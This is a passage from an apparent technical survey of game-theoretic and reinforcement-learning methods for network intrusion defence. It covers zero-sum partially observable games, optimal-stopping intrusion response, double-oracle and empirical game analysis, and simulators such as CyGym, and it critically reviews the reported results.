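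They also prove a bound on exploitability, but it is loose. For a discount factor of 0.9, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a very long game, the bound is 400 times the largest distance from a reachable point to the sample. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 would require a sample within 0.00025 of every reachable point. Discarding less useful points and functions makes the algorithm much faster, but can invalidate the guarantee.

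The results for pursuit games, the test closest to security, were much worse. On a two-by-two grid, all three versions of the algorithm had an exploitability of zero with three stages, but 37, 48 and 1 with four. Two follow-up papers from 2026 do not report results for these games.

*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits each update into two smaller steps, one per player, though the players still act simultaneously in the game itself. For the recycling robots game with ten stages, this cut the computation time from 23,798 seconds to 1,616 and the exploitability from 0.05 to 0.00.

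In October, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, stopped trying to estimate the value across the whole space. Their algorithm keeps one strategy per player and plays the two against each other. At each occupancy state it reaches, a linear program finds a better decision rule for each player, assuming that the player's later rules stay fixed and the opponent responds as well as possible. The algorithm then moves the current strategy part of the way towards the new rule and adds some random exploration. Each cell below gives the running time in seconds, then the exploitability:

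| Game | Stages | Conservative policy iteration | Point-based value iteration (2025) | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared channel | 10 | 100; 0.01 | 637; 0.01 | 380; 0.02 |
| Shared channel | 100 | 1,920; 0.03 | out of time | 10,042; 0.2 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 505; 0.07 | 3,232; 0.06 | 1,249; 0.15 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 4,180; 0.68 | out of time | 13,087; 2 |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | 824; 0.24 | 956; 0.18 | 3,901; 0.3 |

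The new method is fastest in every row, but the 2025 method found less exploitable strategies for the ten-stage versions of recycling robots and adversarial tiger. The table omits the sequential method from earlier in 2026, which had a reported exploitability of 0.02 after 287 seconds on ten-stage adversarial tiger. The times may not be directly comparable, since the October figures include the time spent measuring exploitability.

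CFR+ also improved greatly. In the 2025 tests, it ran out of memory on recycling robots with only five stages. For the October tests, Escudie and colleagues ran it on groups of equivalent histories, and it completed 100 stages. So at least part of its earlier disadvantage came from how it stored histories.

Conservative policy iteration converges to an equilibrium under conditions that include exact updates and sufficient exploration. The exploitability figures are approximate. A game with four states is also much smaller than the one-sided games of several thousand states that researchers have solved. A defender with a real network may therefore do better to assume that the attacker sees everything.

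### Long-run values that never settle

When neither side sees the whole state, the value per stage may not approach a limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and more computing power would not change this. The value does approach a limit if both sides see the state, and Jean-François Mertens conjectured that it does so in all zero-sum repeated games with finitely many states, actions and signals. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved the conjecture with a game that has seven states, two actions and two signals. The players take turns, see each other's actions and the payoffs, and receive the same signals. They therefore always share one belief about the state, so nested beliefs do not cause the failure.

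The payoff is 1 in some states and 0 in the others. While it is 0, the defender can wait or try to switch it to 1, and while it is 1, the attacker can wait or try to switch it to 0. An attempt in the wrong hidden state freezes the payoff for ever. Waiting for n favourable signals in a row lowers that risk to about 2⁻ⁿ, but takes about 2ⁿ⁺¹ stages. The cost of a switch, counting both the delay and the risk, is roughly

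(1 − γ)2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2⁻ⁿ.

The defender can wait for a run of any length, but only even lengths are useful to the attacker. The defender's average payoff is approximately the attacker's cost divided by the sum of the two costs:

| 1 − γ | Defender's best run | Attacker's best run | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/512 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1/2,048 | 5 | 4 or 6 | 0.56 |
| 1/8,192 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
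| 1/32,768 | 7 | 6 or 8 | 0.56 |

The pattern continues forever, so the value has no limit. *Reversibility and Oscillations in Zero-Sum Discounted Stochastic Games* explains that each side's decision about when to leave is well behaved on its own, and that the oscillation comes from coupling the two. Ziliotto also built a game in which the average value over n stages has no limit as n grows. One-sided games can also lack a long-run limit, as in another of his examples, where one player sees the state and the other gets no signal about it.

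Discount factors very close to 1, such as 0.9995 and 0.9999, can give different answers, and raising the factor further may not resolve the difference, so such a factor is not a neutral stand-in for "the long run". It is better to choose the factor from the expected length of the contest and check how much the result changes for nearby values. For any fixed factor below 1, Ziliotto's game has a value, and both sides have optimal stationary strategies based on the shared belief. Shapley's argument still works because discounting shrinks errors about the future by the same factor at every stage.

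Even when a long-run value exists, it may be impossible to compute. In *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026), Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues recount a 2003 proof by Omid Madani and colleagues that approximating the value is undecidable for a single player who receives no signals. Chatterjee and colleagues identify a class of games with shared signals in which the value exists and an algorithm can approximate it, although no algorithm can compute it exactly in every case. Roughly, the condition is that the players' belief about the state keeps having a chance to return close to some fixed belief, wherever it started and however they act. A network might meet this condition if random break-ins and repairs can take it from any state to any other whatever the two sides do. Ziliotto's game does not meet it, because the game can get stuck permanently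 at either payoff.

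## When to respond to a suspected intrusion

A game that tracks every machine soon becomes too large to solve. A simpler game tracks only whether an intrusion is under way, and the defender only decides when to act. Hammar and Stadler introduced such a game in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022). In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), they tested its solution on a working copy of a computer network.

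### Three states and seven responses

The game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion, and ended. Each stage lasts 30 seconds. The attacker decides when to enter and when to leave. The defender has seven responses, which it has to use in a fixed order starting with the cheapest, and decides only when to use the next one:

1. Revoke user certificates and recover accounts that the attacker may have taken over.
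2. Block suspicious internet addresses.
3. Drop traffic that triggers alerts, one priority level at a time (responses 3 to 6).
4. Block all traffic from outside (response 7).

Choosing the best moment to act on the evidence so far is an optimal stopping problem. Here the attacker and the defender each face one, so the game between them is a stopping game. The attacker sees everything except the defender's current choice, and the defender sees only alerts.

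If k responses are left, the defender's payoffs in one stage are:

| | Defender responds | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | −2/k | 0 |
| Intrusion, attacker stays | 20/k | −1 |
| Intrusion, attacker leaves | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a false alarm is therefore 0.29 with the first response and 2 with the last. The game ends when the attacker leaves or the defender uses the last response. The defences in place can also end an intrusion at any stage, with probability 1/(2k), which is 1/14 before the defender has responded and 1/2 when one response is left. The discount factor is 0.99.

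These numbers give rough bounds on the value. If the attacker never enters, the defender gets at most 0. If the defender ignores the alerts and uses all seven responses in a row, it loses at most about 4.97 after discounting, which happens when no attacker ever comes. The value therefore lies between −4.97 and 0.

The payoffs also don't account for how long an outage lasts. The defender loses 2 for blocking every client by mistake, the same as for one minute of intrusion, and the game then ends. A company that depends on its website would want to count a loss for every stage in which customers cannot reach it.

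### The alert model

The defender observes the number of alerts in each stage, weighted by priority. The alerts come from Snort, a widely used program that inspects network traffic for signs of attack. Hammar and Stadler recorded 23,000 stages on their copy of the network and fitted one probability distribution to the counts from stages without an intrusion and another to the counts from stages with one. Most counts were below 1,000 in both cases, but counts well above that were much more common during intrusions.

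Let f(o | 1) be the probability of alert count o during an intrusion and f(o | 0) its probability otherwise. The main theorem assumes that the ratio

f(o | 1) / f(o | 0)

never falls as o rises. In other words, a higher count is never weaker evidence of an intrusion than a lower one. Mathematicians call this property total positivity of order 2. In the fitted model it held for almost all pairs of counts, so the theorem applies approximately.

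### Why a threshold is enough

Suppose the attacker's strategy is fixed and the defender knows it. Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender then has a best response with a simple form. There are seven thresholds,

θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ … ≥ θ₇,

and a defender with k responses left uses the next one exactly when its belief in an intrusion is at least θₖ.

Under the assumption about alerts, a defender with a higher belief now can also expect more alerts and a higher belief in the next stage. This strengthens the case for responding as the belief rises, so if responding is best at one belief, it is also best at every higher one.

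The immediate payoffs help show why the threshold is lower when more responses are left. Let β be the belief in an intrusion, and suppose an attacker who is inside stays. Responding now is worth (20β − 2(1 − β))/k, and waiting is worth −β. Responding is better if

β ≥ 2/(22 + k),

which is 0.069 with seven responses left and 0.087 with one. The true thresholds also take later stages into account, but they are in the same order. An early response costs little if it is wrong and leaves the others available, while the last one is expensive and ends the game.

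The attacker has a similar best response if the defender never becomes less likely to respond as its belief rises, and always responds when it is certain. An attacker who is outside then stays out if the probability that the defender will respond now is above one threshold, and an attacker who is inside leaves if it is above another. Both thresholds depend on k, so there are 14 in total.

This makes the search for a strategy much easier. If a computer rounds the belief to one of 100 levels, a defender with seven possible values of k has 700 situations to plan for. There are 2⁷⁰⁰ ways to choose between responding and waiting in each situation, but only 10¹⁴ ways to choose seven thresholds. A small change in a threshold also usually has a small effect on the payoff, so the computer can improve the thresholds step by step.

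### Learning by fictitious self-play

A defender's best response to one attacker can be exploited by another. If the defender always responds when the belief reaches 0.6, an attacker who knows this can stay until the belief is just below 0.6 and then leave. The defender may therefore need to randomise, as in the shutdown game.

Hammar and Stadler find the odds with a version of fictitious play, a method George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In the game with one guard and two targets, the defender guards A whenever A accounts for more than a quarter of past strikes, and the attacker strikes B whenever the guard has been at A more than three quarters of the time. The players' average strategies approach the equilibrium odds, as in counterfactual regret minimisation.

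Threshold fictitious self-play applies this to the stopping game:

1. Give each player random thresholds.
2. Search for thresholds that do well against the attacker's current strategy, and add them to the defender's list.
3. Do the same for the attacker against the defender's current strategy.
4. Let each player's new strategy be a random choice from its list, and repeat from step 2.

To search for a best response, the algorithm shifts each of a player's thresholds slightly up or down at random and simulates the game. It then simulates the game with every shift reversed. It uses the difference in payoff to estimate how to adjust all the thresholds, so each adjustment takes two simulations regardless of the number of thresholds. The algorithm makes 50 adjustments for each best response.

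A sharp threshold would make this difficult, because a tiny change could switch the action at some beliefs and have no effect at others. The algorithm therefore uses a smooth version, in which the defender responds with probability

1 / (1 + [β(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − β))]⁻²⁰).

With θ = 0.5, the defender responds about 2 per cent of the time at a belief of 0.45 and 98 per cent of the time at 0.55.

The process stops when the estimated exploitability of the strategy pair falls below 0.2. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in a zero-sum game if best responses are exact. Here the best responses come from a noisy search, so the exploitability estimate may be too low.

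### Results on the emulated network

Hammar and Stadler emulated a test network of 31 devices, including a gateway, web servers and databases, by running the real server software in isolated containers on one large computer. Simulated clients used the services, and scripts carried out attacks and responses. A simulation, by contrast, only draws states and alert counts from the fitted probabilities, which makes it fast enough for learning.

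Learning took about five hours per run, and they did four runs. The results stopped improving after about 100 of the 500 rounds. They compared the learned defence with two simple rules:

| Defence | Average length of an intrusion | Client traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 stages | Slightly more than the Snort rule |
| Respond when Snort has dropped 100 packets | 3 stages | Least |
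| Respond to every alert | Close to 0 | Most |

The last rule did so well on intrusion length because it had usually used all seven responses before the attacker arrived. The learned strategy blocked the most attack traffic. Both simple rules did worse as the attacker learned to exploit them, while the learned strategy improved.

The learned odds of responding rise with the belief, which is consistent with the theorem. But Hammar and Stadler say the odds fall when more responses are left, whereas the order of the thresholds implies that they rise. This discrepancy is worth checking before reusing the strategy.

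Hammar and Stadler also compared their algorithm with two general ones. Neural fictitious self-play, which uses neural networks and no thresholds, approached equilibrium much more slowly. Heuristic search value iteration, which narrows upper and lower bounds, reached an approximation error below 5 within an hour. They take this to suggest that it converges about as well as their own algorithm, but the evidence is weak because the two simple strategies described above already place the value within a range of 4.97.

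The learned strategy performed almost as well in the emulation as in the simulation. Hammar and Stadler show this with learning curves but give no single figure for the gap. Each point on a curve is based on 500 simulated games but only five emulated ones per run, because emulated games are slow. Evaluating one run in the emulation took about 12 hours.

### Larger networks

The stopping game can treat a network of any size as one unit, but then the defender cannot respond differently to different machines. In *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) modelled each node of a 64-node network separately. Each node is in one of six zones, which include "shut down" and "traffic redirected". Two yes-or-no variables record whether the attacker has discovered the node and whether the attacker has compromised it. That gives 24 combinations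 per node and 24⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁸⁸, for the network.

Neither side sees the whole state. The defender does not know which nodes the attacker has discovered or compromised, and the attacker does not see how the defender has rearranged them. Both see the same alerts. The defender's payoff rises with working services and falls with intrusions and responses.

Hammar and Stadler split this game into smaller ones in three steps.

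First, they divide the network into ten workflows, which are groups of nodes that together provide a service. Each node except the shared gateway belongs to one workflow. The payoff is a sum over workflows, and they assume that the players' actions in one workflow don't affect the others, so a computer can find best responses for all of them in parallel.

Second, they divide each workflow into single nodes, which is harder because the value of a node depends on the others. The nodes form a tree, and they credit each node with the number of working nodes in its branch, including itself. Suppose requests pass from A to B to C. Shutting down C lowers the credit of A, B and C by one each, a total loss of three. Shutting down A lowers only A's credit, by one. The game for each node can therefore include the full loss from shutting it down without tracking the other nodes.

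Third, they separate which response to use from when to use it. Every response removes the attacker from the node, so the situation afterwards doesn't depend on how far the attacker had got. The node's zone alone determines the best type of response, and the defender's belief affects only the timing. That belief covers three possibilities (undiscovered, discovered and compromised), so a curve replaces the single threshold. The algorithm approximates each curve by a straight line with two adjustable numbers.

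This method reached a low estimated exploitability in the experiments, while neural fictitious self-play made little progress in the same time. Part of the advantage came from solving many small problems in parallel, which the neural method could not do. The learned strategies again did almost as well on an emulated copy of the network as in simulation.

The decomposition relies on strong assumptions. Taking over one node cannot make it easier to take over another, so the model cannot represent a machine that stores everyone's passwords or the interdependent machines of Nguyen and colleagues. The model also values services oddly. In the chain above, it treats losing C as a greater loss than losing A, although in a real service the loss of A could cut clients off from both B and C. A payoff based on which nodes clients can reach would not divide into separate amounts for each node, so the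 proof would no longer work.

### Learning with the wrong model

All these methods assume the players know how the system behaves, including how often alerts occur. Software updates and new users can make that knowledge outdated, and some beliefs are wrong from the start. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first thought it was ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and many organisations responded accordingly, but its purpose was destruction.

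A player's model is misspecified if the true one is not among the possibilities it considers. More data cannot then lead the player to the truth. Hammar and colleagues propose conjectural online learning, in which each player works with a conjecture about the game and revises it during play. At each stage, a player

1. uses the latest signals to update the probabilities of its candidate models by Bayes' rule
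2. draws one model at random with these probabilities
3. plans a few stages ahead as if that model were correct, assuming that it will follow a simple fixed strategy afterwards
4. takes the first action of the plan.

The defender also keeps a conjecture about how many stages ahead the attacker plans.

The method is applied to a game in which the state is the number of compromised servers. At each stage, the attacker can try to compromise another server, and the defender can restore them all at a cost. The attacker sees everything, including the defender's conjectures.

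If the true model stays fixed, the conjectures settle on the candidates that fit the data best. The measure of fit is the average of

ln( true probability of the signal / probability under the candidate ),

where a lower number is better. For example, suppose false alerts occur on 10 per cent of quiet nights, but the defender considers only rates of 2 and 30 per cent. The averages are

- 0.10 ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.084 for the 2 per cent rate
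- 0.10 ln(0.10/0.30) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.70) ≈ 0.116 for the 30 per cent rate.

The defender will therefore settle on 2 per cent. If both rates seemed equally likely at first, the odds in favour of 2 per cent will typically be about 600 to 1 after 200 quiet nights. The defender will then be almost certain of a rate five times too low, and will take false alerts far too seriously.

In a game, the best-fitting model also depends on how the players behave, because their actions affect which signals they see. This leads to a different notion of equilibrium, the Berk–Nash equilibrium. It requires that

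- each player's strategy is the best it can find, given its conjectures and how far ahead it plans
- each player's conjectures fit the signals that these strategies produce as well as any of its candidates can
- the long-run pattern of the defender's beliefs is stable.

Hammar and colleagues prove that if play under their method converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it always converges. Even if it does, the defender loses the protection of a maximin strategy, because its strategy is only a good reply to its model of the attacker and the system, and that model may be wrong.

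They also bound the benefit of planning ahead, assuming that the player's conjectures correctly predict the next ℓ stages. With planning, the shortfall from the best possible result is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times that of the simple fixed strategy. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 18 for one stage and about 7 for ten. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the factor is below 1, which requires at least 29 stages. Computing time grows exponentially with ℓ, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

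The experiments were more encouraging. On an emulated network of 64 servers with ten types of intrusion, the method adapted to changes in traffic, and it blocked a larger share of attacks and let through more client requests than Snort did.

### CSLE

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes the software behind this line of research, the Cyber Security Learning Environment. It is open source and includes 15 ready-made network configurations, more than 50 simulated scenarios and 34 learning algorithms. A user describes a network, and the platform builds an emulated copy, called a digital twin. Measurements from the twin go into a simulation, where a learning algorithm finds a strategy that is then tested on the twin.

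Hammar tried this on four tasks:

- controlling traffic, which includes the stopping game
- rearranging a network, which is the game with 64 nodes
- deciding when to restore copies of a web service that an attacker may have compromised
- deciding how many copies to run.

The strategies did slightly worse in the twin than in simulation but clearly outperformed fixed rules, such as blocking traffic whenever the belief in an intrusion exceeds 0.75.

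Hammar also examined what happens when the simulation is wrong. Suppose that, for every state and pair of actions, the model's transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most δ in total, and that no stage payoff is larger than R in size. For any given pair of strategies, the predicted payoff is then off by at most

δγR/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 and R = 20 as in the stopping game, the bound is 1,980, which is useless because the game's value is between −4.97 and 0.

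In the twin, an intrusion began with probability 0.01 per stage. To test the effect of modelling errors, Hammar trained defenders in simulations that assumed other probabilities. The simulations predicted noticeably different payoffs, but the defenders performed almost equally well in the twin. A wrong model can therefore misestimate an organisation's expected losses and still produce a good strategy. The attacker in this test followed a fixed strategy, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would hold up against an attacker who knew about the modelling error and exploited it.

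### From an emulation to a live network

An emulation is a much better test than a simulation alone. The alerts come from real detection software, and the responses are real commands that take time and can interrupt legitimate users. The modeller can measure how noisy the alerts are instead of guessing. But the simulation's probabilities come from the same emulated network on which the strategy is later tested. Good agreement between simulation and emulation therefore shows that three states and one alert count capture that network well enough, but not that the emulated network resembles a live one.

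The simulated clients are one reason for doubt. In the 31-device network, new clients arrive at a constant average rate of 20 every 30 seconds and choose services at random. In real networks, busy mornings, holidays and software updates change the normal number of alerts. Even the published alert models for the stopping game differ. In the 2023 version most counts are below 1,000, while in Hammar's 2026 version most are below 5,000. A defender who used the first model on the second system would treat an ordinary count of 3,000 as strong evidence of an intrusion.

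None of these experiments tested a strategy on a live network. Hammar and Stadler give safety as a reason, and so does Hammar writing alone. An organisation could take a smaller step by using the strategy only to recommend responses to its staff. This would show how often the strategy raises false alarms in real traffic, but little about attackers who adapt.

The attacker's behaviour inside the network is a bigger problem. In the stopping game, the attacker chooses when to enter and leave, but a script picks each step in between at random from a fixed list. Some of these steps set off many alerts, and a careful intruder would avoid them. The defender's model describes the alerts this script produces, so the guarantee covers only attackers who produce the same pattern of alerts.

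Suppose the alert count is high in 40 per cent of stages during a scripted intrusion and in 5 per cent of stages otherwise. A high count then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 8, and a low count multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Over ten stages, the script typically causes four high counts and six low ones, which together multiply the odds by about 260. A quieter intruder who causes only one high count in ten stages would reduce the odds to about an eighth of their starting value, so the defender would become more confident that the network was safe while the intruder was inside.

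Assuming that the attacker sees everything does not solve this, because the attacker in the model cannot use that knowledge to choose quieter steps. Even in the game with 64 nodes, where the attacker can scan a node, guess passwords or exploit a flaw, the alert probabilities depend only on the node's state, whichever method the attacker chooses.

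## Solving large network games by simulation and learning

In Hammar and Stadler's games, an intruder cannot choose steps that are less likely to set off alerts. A more detailed simulator can include that choice, along with thousands of machines and many kinds of attack. The game is then too large to write down, but the modeller can still pick a strategy for each side, run the simulator and record the payoffs. Researchers call this approach empirical game-theoretic analysis.

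### The double-oracle method

Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the double-oracle method in 2003. It keeps a short list of strategies for each side and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the payoff for every pair of listed strategies by running the simulator many times and averaging.
2. Solve the resulting payoff table.
3. For each side, find a best response to the other side's solution, considering every possible strategy and not just the listed ones.
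4. If a best response does better than the current solution, add it to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Each strategy on a list is a plan for the whole dynamic game, such as a neural network that maps any series of alerts to a response. The defender draws one plan at random before play begins and follows it to the end. The method therefore treats the dynamic game as a whole, whereas Shapley's method solves a separate table for each state.

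Suppose a defender has one guard and three targets, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1. The payoffs are simple enough to work out without a simulator. If both lists start with A, the method goes through three rounds:

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Solution of the small table | Defender's payoff | Strategy to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Strike A | Guard A, strike A | 0 | Strike B |
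| 2 | Guard A | Strike A or B | Guard A, strike B | −2 | Guard B |
| 3 | Guard A or B | Strike A or B | Guard A 60% of the time, strike A 40% of the time | −1.2 | None |

The method stops in the third round because striking C would give the defender a loss of only 1, and guarding C would raise the defender's expected loss to 2.4. It has found the solution using four of the nine payoffs in the full table.

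If neither side's best response improves on the current solution, no other strategy does either, so the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. Until then, every round adds at least one new strategy. With finitely many strategies and exact payoffs, the method therefore ends at an equilibrium, although in the worst case it adds every strategy first.

### When a program has to learn the best response

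In a large network game, even finding an exact best response is too hard. Policy-space response oracles, a 2017 version of the double-oracle method, approximate one with reinforcement learning. A neural network plays many simulated games against the opponent's current mixture of strategies and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. *PoolFlip* (2025) applies this approach to a game in which attackers and defenders compete for control of a resource. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applies the double-oracle method to learned network defenders.

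The learned response doesn't have to be the best one, because any improvement keeps the method going, though it may need more rounds. But the method stops too early if an improvement exists and the learner doesn't find one. Suppose the attacker's learner in the example never finds the option of striking B. The method then settles on guarding A three quarters of the time and C the rest, with an apparent loss of 0.75. Neither learner finds an improvement, so the estimated exploitability is zero. But an attacker who strikes B succeeds every time, and the defender loses 2.

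A learned best response therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this kind of test on a program that plays liar's poker, a bluffing game. Challengers trained against a frozen copy of the program earned about 1 per round when it had little training, and less as its training continued. The decline suggests that the program became harder to exploit, but it could also mean that the best response became harder to learn.

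### Training against one opponent

In ordinary self-play, each side trains against the other's latest strategy, so the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. In the three-target game, if the guard is at A, the attacker learns to strike B. The guard then learns to move to B, the attacker switches to A, and the guard returns to A. Whenever training stops, the defender has a fixed choice that loses 2 or 3 against a best response. The double-oracle method avoids this by keeping the old strategies on the lists, so a new one has to do well against a mixture of them. Fictitious self-play also trains against past strategies.

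Training against a single fixed attacker is even riskier. A defender who only faces strikes on A will learn to guard A all the time, and tests against the same attacker will show perfect results. In *Trident* (2026), learned defenders did far worse against an attacker that adapted to them than against the scripted attackers researchers usually test with. The adaptive attacker was a language model, and a small one trained for the task did better than much larger general models. Four of the defenders came from CAGE 4, part of a series of public challenges for automated network defence.

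### CyGym

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator built specifically for attacker–defender games. Its machines do useful work and have operating systems, applications and known flaws. The attacker can probe machines or exploit their flaws. The defender can scan for intrusions, clean machines, update software, block connections or restore an earlier copy of the network. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like, so an attacker who acts more aggressively is easier to detect.

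Neither side sees the whole state. The attacker may also have a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. Both sides know the odds of each possible exploit, but only the attacker knows which one it has. The defender learns about the exploit once the attacker uses it.

The number of possible actions is enormous because a player can act on any set of machines at once. Lanier and Vorobeychik therefore search for promising actions on each machine separately and then combine them. This can miss attacks that work only in combination, such as attacks on two machines that are worth little separately but a lot together.

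They tested the method on a network modelled on the targets of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against American infrastructure. With a zero-day exploit in play, the average payoffs against the trained attacker were:

| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | −32 | 612 |
| Random actions | −73 | 645 |
| No defence | −108 | 954 |
| Scan every week, reset everything every month | −1,500 | 780 |

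The game is not zero-sum because the defender also cares about completed work and the cost of its own actions. Compared with no defence, the fixed schedule hurts the attacker, but it hurts the defender much more. In the version without a zero-day exploit, the attacker did slightly better against the learned defence (1,328) than against no defence (1,274).

Lanier and Vorobeychik treat the learned strategies' success against simple alternatives as confirmation that they form an approximate equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because an equilibrium strategy has to hold up against every possible opposing strategy, including those the learner failed to find.

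The simulator also leaves out a lot. In the Volt Typhoon version, the network has only two important flaws, an attack always works if the target has the matching flaw, and every completed piece of work has the same value. These simplifications make training practical, but they mean a payoff of −32 is not an estimate of what an attack would cost a real organisation.

### Ten thousand devices

The search in *CyGym* has to consider every device. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) adds a small neural network that scores the devices and passes only the most promising ones to the search, such as four in a network of 10,000. The program also stores its estimates of how good each action is and reuses them in similar situations.

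They compared this method with six others on networks of up to 10,000 devices. The figures are average payoffs per device:

| Devices | New method | 2025 method | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.52 | 24.88 | 50.01 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The new method came first at every network size, but the results are from only two training runs per method. At ten devices, the margins of error were more than 20, far larger than the gap between the top two methods. The competing methods used settings carried over from the smallest network or earlier work, so some might have done better on large networks with more tuning.

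A bigger problem with the measure is that Lanier and Vorobeychik average the payoffs over both players, although they describe the game as zero-sum. In a zero-sum game that average is always zero, so the payoffs in the experiment cannot have been exactly opposed. A higher average could mean a better result for the defender, the attacker or both, and it doesn't show how exploitable either strategy is.

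The savings in computing are clearer. Memory use stayed at about 1.4 gigabytes as the network grew, while some competing methods ran out of memory or became far slower at 20,000 devices.

Ignoring most machines can also make the responses worse. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that these losses add up as the errors in Sorin's bound do, so with their discount factor of 0.99 the total is at most 100 times the largest loss at any one decision. The proof assumes that the program otherwise chooses perfectly and can work out the state from its observations, neither of which holds in practice. In the 1,000-device game, the average payoff levelled off after about three rounds, but that would also happen if the learners had stopped finding improvements.

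### Simulating fewer pairs

The number of simulations grows quickly as each side adds strategies. If each side has 10 strategies, there are 100 pairs to simulate, and an eleventh strategy on each side adds 21 more. Each pair needs several runs because the results vary by chance.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) reduces this computation by simulating only some pairs of attacker and defender strategies. A learned model predicts the other payoffs from all the earlier results. The program solves the payoff table repeatedly with slightly different predictions to estimate which strategies are likely to be in the equilibrium. It then simulates the pairs that matter most to the equilibrium and have the least certain payoffs, plus a few random pairs in case the predictions are badly wrong.

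This works because many payoffs have no effect on whether a solution is an equilibrium. The modeller needs to know only how each side's strategies do against the ones that the other side actually uses. If the lists contain n_D and n_A strategies and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of pairs that matter is

n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A.

In the three-target game, this is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 of the 9 pairs. The only irrelevant one is guarding C against a strike on C. A larger share of the pairs is irrelevant when the lists are long and the equilibrium uses few strategies. With 21 strategies on each side, 80 of the 441 pairs matter if each side uses two, but 360 matter if each side uses twelve.

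Lanier and colleagues first tested the method on artificial games with 21 strategies per side, for which they could calculate the true exploitability. One assigns a hidden quality to each strategy. Another is Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields. Exploitability here is the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching, as a share of the payoff range, after twelve rounds:

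| How the program chooses pairs | Simulated games | Exploitability, hidden quality | Exploitability, Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search, an older method | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| At random | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every pair | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The new method did much better than the alternatives with the same number of simulations. Simulating every pair did better still in Blotto, but in the hidden-quality game the difference was too small to rule out chance. Predicting the missing payoffs accounted for 62 per cent of the improvement over random choice, and choosing the pairs well accounted for the rest.

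The tests on network simulators were much smaller. In CyGym, each side had six strategies, and 25 of the 36 payoffs were already known. A second simulator, whose machines are language-model agents that an attacker can hijack with hidden instructions, had seven strategies per side and 36 of 49 payoffs known. In both, the new method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one extra pair of strategies. In CyGym, choosing the pairs at random worked almost as well if the program still predicted the missing payoffs. In a third simulator, every method that simulated any extra pairs did equally well.

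These exploitability figures cover only the six or seven opponents on the list, so an attacker with a new strategy might do far more damage. Lanier and colleagues also derive an upper bound on exploitability by assuming that each missing payoff is as favourable as possible to a player who switches, but this bound also applies only to strategies already on the lists. The method reduces the work of solving the small table, but the modeller still has to find good attackers to put in it.

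### Two agents on one machine

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other without keeping lists of strategies. The attacker tries to break into a single machine with 10 to 15 ports, the points where outside traffic can enter. Three to seven of them are vulnerable, and a break-in takes at least 300 requests to the same port. The defender can limit traffic, set traps or close ports, but may block ordinary users by mistake.

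When traps had a 60 per cent chance of revealing themselves as anomalies during a scan, the attacker almost never succeeded. Without traps, the attacker succeeded more often, though the defender could still hold it back by limiting traffic more aggressively.

This experiment involves a dynamic game, because both agents learn to act over many stages. But Shahid and colleagues don't compute an equilibrium or train a new attacker against the finished defender, so they haven't shown that either agent solves the game. The attacker may have lost because it was a poor learner. It earns its main reward only after hundreds of requests, and the researchers found that requiring more requests slowed its learning. Both agents also use deep Q-learning, which settles on one action for each observation apart from occasional random exploration. Littman's challengers exploited this weakness in soccer.

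The game is not quite zero-sum either, although the paper describes it that way. The attacker's discount factor is 0.95 and the defender's is 0.90. A break-in ten stages from now therefore counts for 60 per cent of its full value to the attacker, but only 35 per cent to the defender.

Shahid and colleagues note that simultaneous training is unstable because each agent's opponent keeps changing. They suggest training the agents in turn or against a population of opponents, which is close to the double-oracle method.

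### Language models that predict an equilibrium

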